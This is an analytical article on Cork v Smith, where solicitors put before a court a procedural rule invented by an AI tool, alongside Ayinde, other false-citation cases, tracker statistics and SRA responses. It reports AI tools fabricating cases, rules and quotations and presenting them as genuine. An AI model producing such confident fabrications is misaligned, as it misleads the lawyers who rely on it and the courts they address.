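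Mullen assumed that the senior associate had written both letters, because they named her as the person to contact. According to later evidence, the junior solicitor had produced them with the AI tool, so the order, read literally, might have required a statement from that solicitor. The firm instead filed one from the senior associate, and Mullen accepted that it had complied. This choice mattered later, when he considered whether to name the junior solicitor.

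### The *Ayinde* decision

To decide what to do about the lawyers, Mullen relied on *Ayinde v Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar* (Sharp, 2025), a judgment given on 6 June 2025, almost ten months before the first letter. It dealt with two cases in which lawyers had given courts false citations. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior judge and President of the King's Bench Division, heard the cases with Mr Justice Johnson.

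Both cases came to them under the Hamid jurisdiction, named after a 2012 case. This jurisdiction is part of the High Court's inherent power to regulate its own procedures and enforce lawyers' duties to the court. In each case, the original judge sent the papers to a designated "Hamid judge", and the matter then went to a Divisional Court, where more than one judge sits. Mullen kept *Cork v Smith* in his own court but applied the same principles.

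Frederick Ayinde had challenged the London Borough of Haringey for not housing him while it reviewed a decision about his priority for housing. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist, including one supposedly from the Court of Appeal. Another had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act required the council to provide accommodation, although the section only allows it to.

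The council's solicitor wrote twice to say that the cases could not be found. The barrister drafted a reply calling the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and refusing to explain them, and the law centre that had instructed her sent it almost unchanged. At a hearing in April 2025, the barrister said she had taken one of the cases from a list she kept, along with a box of photocopied judgments. Mr Justice Ritchie rejected this because the case did not exist and so could not have been photocopied. He ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and had both referred to their regulators.

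The barrister told the Divisional Court that she had not used AI tools for her research. She later added that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. Sharp thought the barrister had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and was now untruthfully denying it. The court referred the barrister to the Bar Standards Board and her instructing solicitor to the SRA. It found that a paralegal who had passed the messages on was not at fault.

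The other case was an £89.4 million claim by Hamad Al-Haroun against Qatar National Bank and a related company. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, and many of the real cases did not contain the quoted passages or support the argument. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. One of the fake decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge who was dealing with his application. Sharp observed that such a deception, if deliberate, was always going to fail, and she accepted that the solicitor had not known the cases were fake. The court referred the solicitor to the SRA, although he had already reported himself.

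Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. She listed the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official law reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty extends to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, and she compared it to the responsibility of a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work. On that comparison, not knowing about the AI gave the supervisors in *Cork* little excuse, because they were relying on a junior colleague's research in any case.

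Sharp also expected managing partners, heads of barristers' chambers and regulators to take practical measures, because published guidance had not been enough. She warned that courts would ask in future Hamid hearings whether those leaders had done so.

### The conduct rules

Sharp summarised the parts of the SRA's code of conduct that apply when a solicitor gives a court false material, and Mullen quoted her summary in full. Solicitors must:

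- not mislead the court or others, including by omission (rule 1.4);
- put forward only statements and arguments that are properly arguable (rule 2.4);
- not waste the court's time (rule 2.6);
- draw the court's attention to relevant cases and legislation that they know of and that are likely to affect the outcome materially (rule 2.7);
- provide a competent service (rule 3.2);
- remain accountable for work that others carry out on their behalf (rule 3.5).

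Mullen found at least a prima facie case (enough evidence to call for an answer) that the lawyers had misled the court and wasted its time. The partner and the senior associate were implicated partly under rule 3.5, because they were accountable for the junior solicitor's work.

In Sharp's summary, the barristers' rule forbids misleading a court "knowingly or recklessly", but the solicitors' rule has no such qualification. This helps explain how Mullen could accept that the two supervisors had been honest and still think the SRA had something to investigate.

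### The available sanctions and the seven factors

Sharp said a court can publicly admonish a lawyer, make a costs order, strike out a case, refer the lawyer to a regulator, start contempt proceedings or refer the matter to the police. A wasted costs order, like the one against Ayinde's lawyers, makes lawyers pay unnecessary costs they caused by acting improperly, unreasonably or negligently.

Referral to the police is for the most serious cases, in which a lawyer deliberately uses false material to interfere with justice. The maximum sentence for that crime is life imprisonment. Sharp knew of one case, which did not involve AI, in which a barrister went to prison for 12 months for arranging for a fake authority to be put before a court.

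Sharp also gave seven factors for choosing a response, and Mullen considered each of them.

He began with the importance of enforcing proper standards. This weighed heavily in *Cork* because the application was unopposed, so the court was unusually vulnerable to carelessness by the applicants' solicitors.

The supervisors had not intended to mislead anyone, but they should have checked the rule before the firm cited it to the court. The junior solicitor did not appear to have been candid with them.

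The lawyers had plainly not given an immediate, full and truthful explanation. Their second letter contained another misleading statement, even though the court had already pointed out the first. The firm did much better once it received the order of 16 April. Mullen thought the supervisors' statements were frank and, as far as he could tell, truthful, and he gave the firm credit for handing over the chats.

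The remaining factors mostly favoured the lawyers. To limit the damage, Pinsent Masons had agreed to cover its former clients' extra costs and was reviewing its AI policies and safeguards. Other parties had incurred little time and expense, as far as Mullen knew, though the court itself had wasted "a good deal" of time on the letters, the order, the hearing and the judgment. The effect on the underlying case was modest, since the applicants got most of what they wanted after some delay.

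The last factor was the overriding objective, the principle that courts should deal with cases justly and at proportionate cost. Mullen took this mainly as a reason not to spend more time on the matter when other cases were waiting.

The harm was slight, but the conduct was serious. A court that looked only at harm might have stopped at a reprimand, but Sharp's judgment in *Ayinde* made that difficult. Lawyers in that case had argued that public criticism reduced the need for further action. Sharp accepted that such criticism has a real impact, but held that fake material is so dangerous to the administration of justice that admonishment alone will rarely be enough. Mullen saw nothing exceptional about *Cork* that would justify admonishment alone, because the firm had misled the court "not once but twice".

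### Why nobody faced contempt proceedings

A lawyer who gives a court false material can be in contempt, and face up to two years in prison, if they knew it was false or did not honestly believe it was true. Negligence is not enough, because this kind of contempt is a deliberate interference with the administration of justice. A solicitor who honestly believes in a rule that does not exist is therefore not in contempt, even if they were very careless.

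Mullen had no reason to think the supervisors had doubted either letter, so the matter ended there for them. The junior solicitor's position was harder, because they had asked the AI tool for the rule's exact wording and had been repeatedly advised to check it. The solicitor could have lacked an honest belief in the rule without knowing it was false. Mullen questioned whether the solicitor could have believed the first letter after those warnings, or the second after the tool had advised checking that it matched what had happened.

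Under rule 81.6 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which govern civil cases in England and Wales, a judge who thinks someone may have committed a contempt must consider whether to start contempt proceedings, even if nobody has asked for them. According to the judgment in *Glaister & Anor v Assistant Coroner for North Wales*, the court can either issue a summons or refer the case to the Attorney General or the Solicitor General. The contempt then has to be proved to the criminal standard.

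In *Ayinde*, Sharp held that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, since both possible explanations amounted to contempt, but she decided not to start them. Some facts would have been hard to settle in a summary procedure, and a case against the barrister alone could not have dealt with possible failings by the people who trained and supervised her. The barrister was also extremely junior, had difficult circumstances at home and at work, and already faced public criticism and an investigation by her regulator. The court's main concern was that lawyers should understand the consequences of not checking AI research. Sharp stressed that the decision was not a precedent.

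Mullen also decided against proceedings, but he never clearly completed the first stage. He wrote that the junior solicitor had a right to a fair hearing under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so he would need their evidence and submissions before he could form a settled view on whether there might have been a contempt. He then concluded that going further would be disproportionate because the harm was limited, the junior solicitor was inexperienced, and the SRA was better placed to examine how all three lawyers had dealt with one another.

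This reasoning is slightly odd, because "may have been committed" is a low threshold. Mullen's own questions about the junior solicitor's honesty seem enough to meet it, and he could have said so and then declined to proceed, as Sharp did. But the result would have been the same, and he would have had to say publicly that a person who had not been heard might be guilty of contempt.

### Costs and the referral to the SRA

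Pinsent Masons agreed to pay its former clients' costs arising from the court's query of 20 March, including the cost of instructing new solicitors. The applicants also had a barrister at the hearing on 18 May to help with any questions of insolvency law. Mullen thought that reasonable, even though he had excused Anthony Cork from attending. Mullen made no wasted costs order. The judgment does not give the amount the firm paid.

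By the time of the hearing, the firm had also referred itself to the SRA and promised to cooperate. Its barrister, Paul Mitchell KC, argued that the court therefore needed to do nothing more, though he accepted that it could make its own referral and identify particular issues.

The firm's report did not name the junior solicitor. After the hearing, the firm's solicitors told the court that the junior solicitor had emailed the SRA to identify themselves as "Lawyer A", and that the firm's compliance officer had confirmed that the email was part of the report. This satisfied Mullen that the SRA knew who all three lawyers were, and he made no referral of his own. He ordered Pinsent Masons to send the SRA his judgment within two working days.

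He identified two matters as particularly important for the SRA to explore:

- how far the junior solicitor had checked the AI's references, and whether they honestly believed that what the first letter told the court was true;
- why the junior solicitor had produced a misleading explanation in the second letter, and whether they honestly believed that explanation.

The SRA could consider these against any training the junior solicitor had received on AI. Both questions are about the junior solicitor, but Mullen left the SRA to decide whether any of the three had broken its rules and what the penalty should be. Disciplinary proceedings can end a career. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reports that a foreign lawyer registered in England lost the right to practise in September 2026 after using misleading AI-generated quotations in his own disciplinary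 case.

### What a candid second letter might have changed

Near the end of his judgment, Mullen said that if the second letter had plainly given the true reason for the invented rule, with a proper apology, he might have concluded that the error was regrettable but had done no harm. He might then have required only that the firm pay its clients' costs for the first letter. Menzies drew the lesson that errors need not be fatal and that how a professional handles them is critical.

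The remark was generous but cautious ("it may be"). Sharp had said that false citations are likely to justify a referral to the regulator, whether or not AI caused them. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* had admitted his mistake, apologised and reported himself, and her court still referred him. A prompt confession may therefore not always spare a lawyer a referral to the SRA.

The remark still fits the seven factors. A truthful letter on 15 April would have given the court the immediate explanation it was entitled to and made the order, the witness statements and the hearing largely unnecessary. But the senior associate did not know that the junior solicitor had used AI, so a truthful letter depended on the junior solicitor volunteering this or the senior associate asking about it.

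### Whether the right people were named

The judgment names the partner and the senior associate, whom Mullen believed to have been honest, but not the junior solicitor, whose honesty he questioned. On its face, that seems the wrong way round, and Mullen accepted that public admonishment had "little teeth" for someone who was not named.

Legal Futures' *Junior solicitor used AI to draft misleading letters to court* reported that the firm had sought to protect the junior solicitor. Mullen had his own reasons for not naming them. He had strongly criticised their conduct from documents alone, so fairness would have required letting them respond before he named them, and he did not want to spend more court time on that. The supervisors had already given their accounts.

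Other courts have been more willing to name people. In *Ayinde*, the court named both the trainee barrister and the blameless paralegal. In a family case reported by the Law Gazette, the judge invited written submissions on whether to name a woman who had cited false cases while representing herself, and then named her. Written submissions from the junior solicitor would probably not have taken much time.

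The court did not name the junior solicitor, partly because the firm had decided not to file a statement from them. An employer with worse motives could do the same to decide which of its staff a court criticises in public.

Ward-Brennan, in *Pinsent Masons is not the only City law firm*, argued that the junior solicitor seemed to be taking most of the blame and that it should shift to the senior associate and the partner, since clients instruct a partner and pay for that partner's judgement. The barrister Edward Levey KC told the Law Gazette that AI can make junior lawyers too confident to ask for help, and can make them look more knowledgeable than they are, so their seniors check their work less.

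Naming the supervisors was justified, since each approved an incorrect letter and both were accountable for the work. Leaving the junior solicitor unnamed was also defensible while nobody had heard their side. Mullen's argument about court time is weaker, because the junior solicitor's honesty was the most serious question in the case. But the SRA could still investigate the junior solicitor even though the judgment didn't name them.

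### Whether the outcome was too lenient or too harsh

The argument that Mullen was too lenient starts from his own finding that admonishment was not enough, even though it was the only sanction the court itself imposed. The referral and the payment of costs were the firm's own steps. In *Ayinde*, by contrast, the court made its own referrals even for lawyers who had already reported themselves.

*Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (Grimshaw, 2026), decided the previous month, was a small-claims appeal in which solicitors had filed wrong and irrelevant citations, apparently produced with AI. All the cases seemed to exist, and the firm had instructed a barrister to write a replacement argument that acknowledged the errors. Judge Grimshaw applied the same tests and rejected contempt proceedings, but he named both solicitors and referred them and their firm to the SRA himself. Pinsent Masons'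 conduct seems worse, because the firm relied on a rule that did not exist and then gave a false explanation for it.

The practical difference is small, however, because both groups of lawyers ended up with a critical public judgment and a file at the SRA. Mullen's two questions had the same effect as a formal referral, and a second report of the same facts would have added little. Dino (2026) reported in *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors* that by August the SRA was investigating possible misuse of AI by solicitors more widely. Whether the lawyers were treated leniently depends mostly on what the SRA decides.

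The outcome may also seem too harsh, at least for the partner. He approved the first letter without checking the quotation, but nobody showed him the second. Mullen said that the first letter might have needed no further action if a truthful explanation had followed it, so much of the case for admonishing anyone arguably came from the second letter.

The partner was responsible for supervising both of the lawyers who produced the work. Rule 3.5 would mean little if a partner could avoid accountability by not being told. That justifies including him in the admonishment, but it does not make his fault equal to theirs. In his reasons, Mullen criticises only the senior associate for failing to investigate after the court's email, but his formal conclusion admonishes both supervisors in the same sentence and the same terms.

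## How the case compares with other false citations, and how common they are

Nobody knows how many false citations lawyers and litigants put before the courts. The available lists include only those that came to light. The most useful lists for comparison with *Cork v Smith* are a British one and a worldwide one, and both grew quickly in 2026.

### The British and worldwide counts

Matthew Lee, a barrister at Doughty Street Chambers, keeps the British list. Lee (2026) reported in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that it had reached 100 entries on 28 October, up from the 76 he had counted eight weeks earlier in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026). In February 2025 he knew of only two or three, and he expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

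Lee's research includes suspected and disputed AI errors as well as confirmed ones, and some related incidents of false citation, so an entry doesn't mean that anyone used AI or behaved badly. He also counts entries, which are not always separate judgments.

He provisionally classifies 64% of the entries as involving litigants in person, people who conduct a case without a lawyer (he includes lawyers representing themselves and companies without a lawyer), 18% as involving lawyers or law-firm teams, and the remaining 18% as mixed or unclear. The Employment Tribunal accounts for 24% of the entries, the First-tier Tribunal for 21%, the High Court for 17% and the Upper Tribunal for 16%.

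Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the worldwide list, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He makes a few discretionary exceptions for decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. His rule is stricter than Lee's, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

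| Date | Cases in Charlotin's database |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | 206 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The July 2025 figure comes from MPR News (2025). The October 2026 figure comes from a Vaquill blog post, which places 1,492 of the cases in the United States. The database grew by about four cases a day between the first two dates and by about five a day after that. These rates show how quickly cases were found, since Charlotin also adds older decisions when he learns of them.

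Most of the recorded errors concern case law. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers May 2023 to mid-December 2025, found that fabricated citations were the most frequent type, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also common. The AI model was not identified in most incidents. The products identified included ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, the AI tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis, and the proofreading program Grammarly.

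### Why the counts are not error rates

The 100 British entries can't be turned into an error rate, because there is no total of court filings to divide them by, let alone a total of filings prepared with AI. The mistake could be very rare in the profession or happen every day.

The number of false citations is uncertain too. A false citation gets onto a list only if somebody notices it, it becomes public through a court decision or some other route, and the person keeping the list hears about it. An error is probably much less likely to be noticed in an unopposed application like the one in *Cork v Smith* than in a case with a lawyer on the other side.

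To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose solicitors file 10,000 documents in contested cases and 10,000 in uncontested ones, and 1% of the documents in each group contain a false citation. Opponents notice 60% of the errors in the contested cases, and judges notice 20% of the errors that remain in both groups.

| | Contested cases | Uncontested cases |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with a false citation | 100 | 100 |
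| Noticed by an opponent | 60 | 0 |
| Noticed by the judge | 8 | 20 |
| Total noticed | 68 | 20 |
| Never noticed | 32 | 80 |

The error rate is the same in both kinds of case, but the list would show 68 errors in contested cases and 20 in uncontested ones. A reader could wrongly conclude that lawyers are more than three times as careless in contested cases. If lawyers in uncontested cases made twice as many errors, the list would show 40 of them, and those cases would still look safer. The actual number of errors can't be calculated from the list alone, because 20 recorded errors could mean 100 actual errors with a 20% chance of detection, or 1,000 with a 2% chance.

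Real opponents are less dependable than those in the example. In one of the immigration cases described below, the Home Office complained about several statements in the other side's document, but the judge demanded an explanation because of the false citations, which he found himself. Opponents can also keep errors off the list, because if a lawyer points out a fake case privately and the other side withdraws it, there may be no judgment to record. If half of the 60 errors that opponents notice ended this way, the contested total in the example would fall from 68 to 38.

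How lawyers respond also affects the count. If the second letter had been candid, Mullen might have let the matter end with costs. He would then probably have had no reason to publish a judgment about the invented rule, and the error would have stayed in the court's correspondence. So the lists probably underrepresent lawyers who owned up at once, compared with those who were evasive.

The growth in recorded cases is also hard to interpret. More people use AI, but judges have become more suspicious, and readers send new cases to both compilers. There is some evidence of a real increase in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, where the judges, Lindsley, Keith and Blundell (2026), wrote that their tribunal had seen a considerable rise in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025, after the warnings in *Ayinde*. They gave no figures, and they too may have been looking harder.

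Similarly, the 64% doesn't show that litigants in person make more of these errors than lawyers do. Many people appear without a lawyer in the Employment Tribunal and the First-tier Tribunal, which account for 45% of Lee's entries. Judges may also check an unrepresented person's citations more readily than those of a large firm. Lee warns against using his figures to compare groups. In a 2025 interview with the American broadcaster NPR, reported by MPR News, Charlotin said he suspected there were many more cases than he had recorded.

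### Two immigration cases in the Upper Tribunal

Three judges of the Upper Tribunal issued *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* in November 2025, four months before the first letter in *Cork*. The tribunal hears immigration appeals and some challenges to Home Office decisions, and the "UK" in the case name stands for an anonymous appellant. The decision deals with two unrelated sets of lawyers under the Hamid jurisdiction.

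In one of the cases, an immigration adviser cited a Court of Appeal decision called *Horleston*. No such decision exists, and the reference number he gave belongs to a case about equal pay for female support staff. When the tribunal asked for an explanation, he replied the same day that the citation was human error and that he had "unequivocally" not used an AI language model. Before the hearing he went through his browsing history, found nothing to explain the citation, and accepted that AI might have produced it. His best guess was that he had accidentally clicked on Google's "AI Mode".

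The judges tried Google's AI themselves. It named the judges who had supposedly decided *Horleston*, and gave different names when the question was reworded. Each set of names was plausible because those judges really had been sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time.

The adviser reported himself to the SRA and to the regulator of immigration advisers the day before the hearing. The tribunal did not refer him, but said it would have done so if he had not reported himself. He had also uploaded clients' emails and Home Office letters to ChatGPT, which the judges treated as a breach of confidentiality.

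The other case is more like the Pinsent Masons one, because a junior had drafted the document and a solicitor had failed to check it. In *Munir*, the firm's grounds for challenging a visa refusal ran to 20 single-spaced pages and contained four badly wrong citations. One of them put a decision by Judge Blundell, who was reading the papers, in the wrong court and attributed to it a conclusion he had not reached.

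The solicitor blamed a part-time trainee who had relied on an old template, blogs and personal notes. At the hearing he called the author a "very junior caseworker", then admitted under questioning that the author was his brother. He offered the judges a spreadsheet of who had worked on each case, but this case was not in it. He said the entry had been deleted in March, three months before his firm started the proceedings. Although he was the firm's compliance officer, he believed that his staff could not use AI. They all had access to Google. The tribunal referred him to the SRA.

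Lindsley and colleagues also held that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work, because the supervisor has also failed to help the junior develop. It did not matter to them whether the mistake was made by "a hapless trainee or by ChatGPT". Mullen didn't mention this decision, but it supports his choice to criticise the senior associate and the partner by name. It is less useful for the second letter, where the most serious doubt was about the junior solicitor's honesty rather than supervision.

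By the time of the decision, the tribunal had changed the form for starting a judicial review. A lawyer must now sign a statement that every authority cited exists, can be found at the reference given, and supports the point being made. Rule 12.37(5) exists and anyone can find it, so a solicitor could have honestly confirmed the first two points without reading it, but not the third. The statement covers only that tribunal's form and the documents attached to it, whereas Pinsent Masons cited the invented rule in a letter.

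### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

A month before Mullen's judgment, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known law firms in New York, made a similar admission in another insolvency case, where it also acted for insolvency practitioners. Its clients were the provisional liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, which Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026) describes as the debtor at the centre of an alleged Cambodian fraud and trafficking ring. On 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion asking for, among other things, orders without notice to the other side.

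The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. The Sullivan & Cromwell partner in charge learned of them on the evening of Thursday 16 April, phoned Boies Schiller Flexner on Friday to thank the firm and apologise, and wrote to the judge on Saturday. In his letter, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), he admitted that some of the errors were AI hallucinations and took responsibility for them. An attached schedule corrected case names, page numbers and quotations, among other things, in 21 paragraphs of the motion. The firm said that some mistakes seemed to be partly or wholly human, but the schedule doesn't show which.

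The firm filed the motion even though its written safeguards were stricter than anything Mullen quoted from Pinsent Masons' policy. Its lawyers could not use generative AI until they had completed two training modules, which the firm tracked. They were taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to check every AI-generated citation independently, and the firm had a separate citation review that applied whether or not anyone had used AI.

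Sullivan & Cromwell's letter was prompt and frank about the result, but it didn't identify the tool, describe how the lawyers had used it, or explain why the citation review failed. Pinsent Masons took much longer to tell the truth but then disclosed far more, including the chats. Sullivan & Cromwell was under no court order to provide those details when it wrote.

No sanction against the firm appears to have been reported. Four days after the letter, the judge allowed the liquidators to begin gathering information in the United States, so the errors don't seem to have done their case lasting harm.

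### The four cases side by side

| | Immigration adviser | *Munir* | *Prince Global* | *Cork v Smith* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False material | One case | Four case citations | Case citations and quotations | One rule |
| Who noticed | The tribunal | The judge | The opposing firm | The judge |
| Safeguards | A policy against using AI for legal arguments | No warnings to staff about AI | Compulsory training, a duty to verify, citation review | A written AI policy and ordinary supervision |
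| First explanation | Human error, with a denial of AI use | A trainee's mistakes | AI errors, with an apology | A summary of real provisions |
| Outcome | Reported himself to regulators | Tribunal referred the solicitor to the SRA | No reported sanction | Public admonishment, after the firm reported itself |

The lawyers who gave the fullest explanation at the outset seem to have been treated most leniently. In another American example of this, ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports that a federal judge in Oregon imposed no formal sanction on the firm Buchalter after an associate took responsibility for hallucinated cases and the firm promised to educate its lawyers.

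But a handful of cases is too few to establish that candour was the reason, and the two countries' courts may have different practices. English judges now treat a report to the regulator as the normal consequence of a false citation. If Sullivan & Cromwell had written the same letter to the High Court in London, the firm might well have had to report itself too.

### What is unusual about *Cork v Smith*

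In *Cork* the AI tool invented legislation, while most recorded errors involve cases. *Cork* isn't the only exception. One of Sullivan & Cromwell's corrections appears to withdraw a claim that section 1519(b) of the US Bankruptcy Code permits relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without hearing the other side. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* also reports that the motion misquoted the Code. But that phrase was one of many errors, whereas the invented rule was the whole argument in *Cork*.

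Like the invented rule, fake cases often carry a real reference. *Horleston* did, and so did both fictitious authorities in *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025). Their references belonged to real decisions, one about compulsory purchase and the other about asylum. As with Rule 12.37(5), anyone who followed the references would have found a genuine source about something else and seen the problem immediately.

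Pinsent Masons' approval of the AI tool probably worried other law firms more. Mason wrote in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* that most earlier English cases had involved individuals using AI without much oversight, and that this one alarmed the leaders of law firms. The Upper Tribunal had warned about "non-specialist" AI and praised legal AI used by trained professionals. *Cork* shows that a firm's approval of a tool does not make the tool's answers safe to cite.

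Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* draws the same lesson and adds that smaller firms run even greater risks with free online tools. That may be true in general, but this case can't support it, because nobody outside Pinsent Masons knows what model the pilot used or whether it was any better than a free one.

Lawyers have followed a false citation with a second misleading statement before. In *Mata v Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Charlotin, when the court and the other side challenged the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and made them write to their client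 and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

AI had helped lawyers defend material it had invented before, but *Cork* adds a record of how that happened. The immigration adviser could only guess where *Horleston* came from, and the solicitor in *Munir* couldn't produce a reliable note of who had worked on the file. Mullen had the junior solicitor's questions, the tool's answers and its repeated advice to check the rule, and he published long extracts. These records make the case very useful for studying how such errors get through, though it is a poor guide to how common they are.

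Publishing false law may carry a small risk. A tribunal judge whose decision Lee quotes left out the names of the suspected fake cases, in case a language model picked them up from the published decision and cited them again. Legal databases face a related problem, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how they have chosen to represent hallucinated authorities. Mullen could hardly have explained the case without printing the invented rule in full under its real number, and he included the genuine text close by.

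### Whether later judgments have cited the case

No later judgment appears to have cited *Cork v Smith*, though one could easily exist, because many county court and tribunal decisions never reach a searchable database. Still, the case doesn't seem to have become a standard authority.

There are good reasons for that. A judge who needs the principles on false citations can take them from *Ayinde*, as Mullen did, and that decision carries more weight because a Divisional Court made it. A judge dealing with a failure of supervision can turn to *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, which states a general rule about it. Mullen expressly left the insolvency question undecided, though a new authority on it would have been useful.

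So far, the case has mainly influenced lawyers writing for other lawyers. Mason uses it in an article about training, and Gatehouse Chambers uses it to warn against relying too heavily on a firm's own AI system.

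## What the firm, the regulator and the rule-makers did next

Pinsent Masons apologised and promised better safeguards. In August 2026 the SRA cited the case in a warning about AI, and in October an official advisory body recommended new court rules. The SRA does not appear to have announced any decision about the firm or its three lawyers by early December. Most of the new measures would probably not have stopped the first letter.

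### Pinsent Masons' apology and safeguards

Pinsent Masons said it had "apologised unreservedly to the Court" and was taking steps to strengthen its processes and oversight, according to City AM's *Top City law firm slammed for 'misleading' AI letters sent to court*. The firm declined to say more because the matter had been before the court.

Mullen also had evidence from the partner who chairs the firm's innovation board. Legal Futures reported that Mullen had "no doubt" the firm was taking the matter very seriously and trying to address the risks. He was judging the firm's intentions, since it was too early to know whether the safeguards worked.

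LawFuel reported that the firm had already added safeguards to the AI pilot, but the firm's own statement described work in progress. Pinsent Masons does not appear to have published an account of the changes since, so it is unclear whether staff must now tell a supervisor when they have used AI, or whether someone must compare each quotation with its source. The firm's earlier policy already told users to fact-check everything, so repeating that instruction would add little.

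### Where the SRA's investigation stands

In late May, an SRA spokesperson told City AM that the regulator was looking into the firm's report "before deciding on any potential next steps". That sounds like an initial assessment rather than a full investigation. In August the SRA said it had a number of AI investigations under way, but it's unclear from press reports of the announcement whether Pinsent Masons was the subject of one.

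The SRA may still have the file open, although there has been no news. Mullen's two questions for it were about what the junior solicitor honestly believed, and it can hardly answer them without evidence from that solicitor, whom the court never heard. Disciplinary cases can also be slow. The foreign lawyer who lost his right to practise in September 2026 did so over a criminal conviction from 2024.

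### The supervision guidance of June 2026

The SRA (2026) published new guidance on supervision on 12 June, three weeks after Mullen's judgment, in response to a different case, *Mazur*. In that case, the Court of Appeal had ruled on what staff who are not regulated lawyers may do in litigation under a regulated lawyer's supervision. The SRA's announcement did not mention AI. It described case studies and fuller advice on how and when to delegate tasks and how a solicitor can demonstrate responsibility for delegated work.

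The advice on demonstrating responsibility is more relevant to Pinsent Masons than the question in *Mazur*, which did not arise because the junior solicitor was qualified. The partner and the senior associate could show that they had approved the first letter, but not that anyone had looked up the rule it quoted.

The SRA also told firms to take a "risk-based approach" to supervision. This is sensible in general but might not have helped here, because a firm could easily have classed an unopposed block transfer as low-risk and reviewed it lightly, even though errors are harder to catch when there is no opponent.

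### What the warning notice requires

The SRA addressed its warning notice of 17 August, *Misuse of AI* (2026), to every firm and individual it regulates. The notice covers false information in "court, or other, documents", which would include letters, and confidential client information entered into AI tools without proper safeguards.

The notice explains how the SRA thinks the existing codes of conduct apply to AI. It creates no new rules and leaves firms to choose their own methods, but the SRA will take it into account when using its powers and warns that anyone who fails to have "proper regard" to it risks disciplinary action. Solicitors would now find it very hard to claim they didn't know about AI hallucinations.

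| Who | What the SRA expects |
|---|---|
| Individual solicitors | Remain accountable for their work however they prepared it, and make sure that every case they cite is genuine, relevant, verifiable and supports the argument |
| Supervisors | Review and supervise work adequately, and make sure the people they manage are competent and up to date |
| Firms | Have effective governance, controls and systems for supervising client matters |
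| Compliance officers | Take all reasonable steps to ensure that the firm follows the rules, including those on supervision |

The SRA also reminds firms that at least one person supervising their regulated work must have practised as a lawyer for three years. Both supervisors in *Cork* had easily exceeded that, so experience alone was not enough to prevent the error.

The expectation that supervisors keep their staff up to date relates more closely to what went wrong. The senior associate had not known about hallucinations, and rule 3.6 of the solicitors' code, which the SRA quotes in the notice, required her managers to keep her professional knowledge current.

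The notice's most specific instruction is to verify "named case law authorities", but Pinsent Masons had cited legislation. Solicitors' general duties also cover invented rules, so nobody could use the wording as a defence. However, if a firm copied this instruction into a checklist, the first letter could pass the check. The SRA also discusses in-house AI tools mainly as a confidentiality risk, although the tool in *Cork* was an internal pilot and the problem was accuracy.

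The notice has only one sentence on *Cork*, about lawyers' responsibilities and how courts will treat errors caused by unchecked hallucinations. The SRA did not discuss the second letter, which was a different kind of failure.

### The 42 reports

The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*. The issues under investigation included inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. Some reports came from senior judges, and in several cases solicitors reported themselves.

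These are reports rather than findings, although the Law Gazette described them as complaints of "AI-related wrongdoing". Their number is still high compared with the published cases. Only about 18 to 36 of the 100 entries on Matthew Lee's British list appear to involve lawyers, and his list covers a longer period. The SRA probably hears of incidents that never lead to a published judgment. But its total may include confidentiality breaches, which Lee's list was not designed to record, and duplicate reports of the same incident.

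The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, welcomed the notice. Its vice president, Brett Dixon, said the SRA would need to keep providing "swift and clear guidance" as the technology changed. In October the Law Society issued its own statement. Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns* summarised the message as a duty to stay competent and accountable when using AI, which was also the position in *Ayinde* 16 months earlier.

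### The *Kumar* decision

The strike-off in September shows how severe a sanction can be. It was the first case involving AI hallucinations for the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which hears serious cases brought by the SRA. Rose reported that the case against Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer, began with his conviction for knowingly employing a former immigration client whose status barred them from working.

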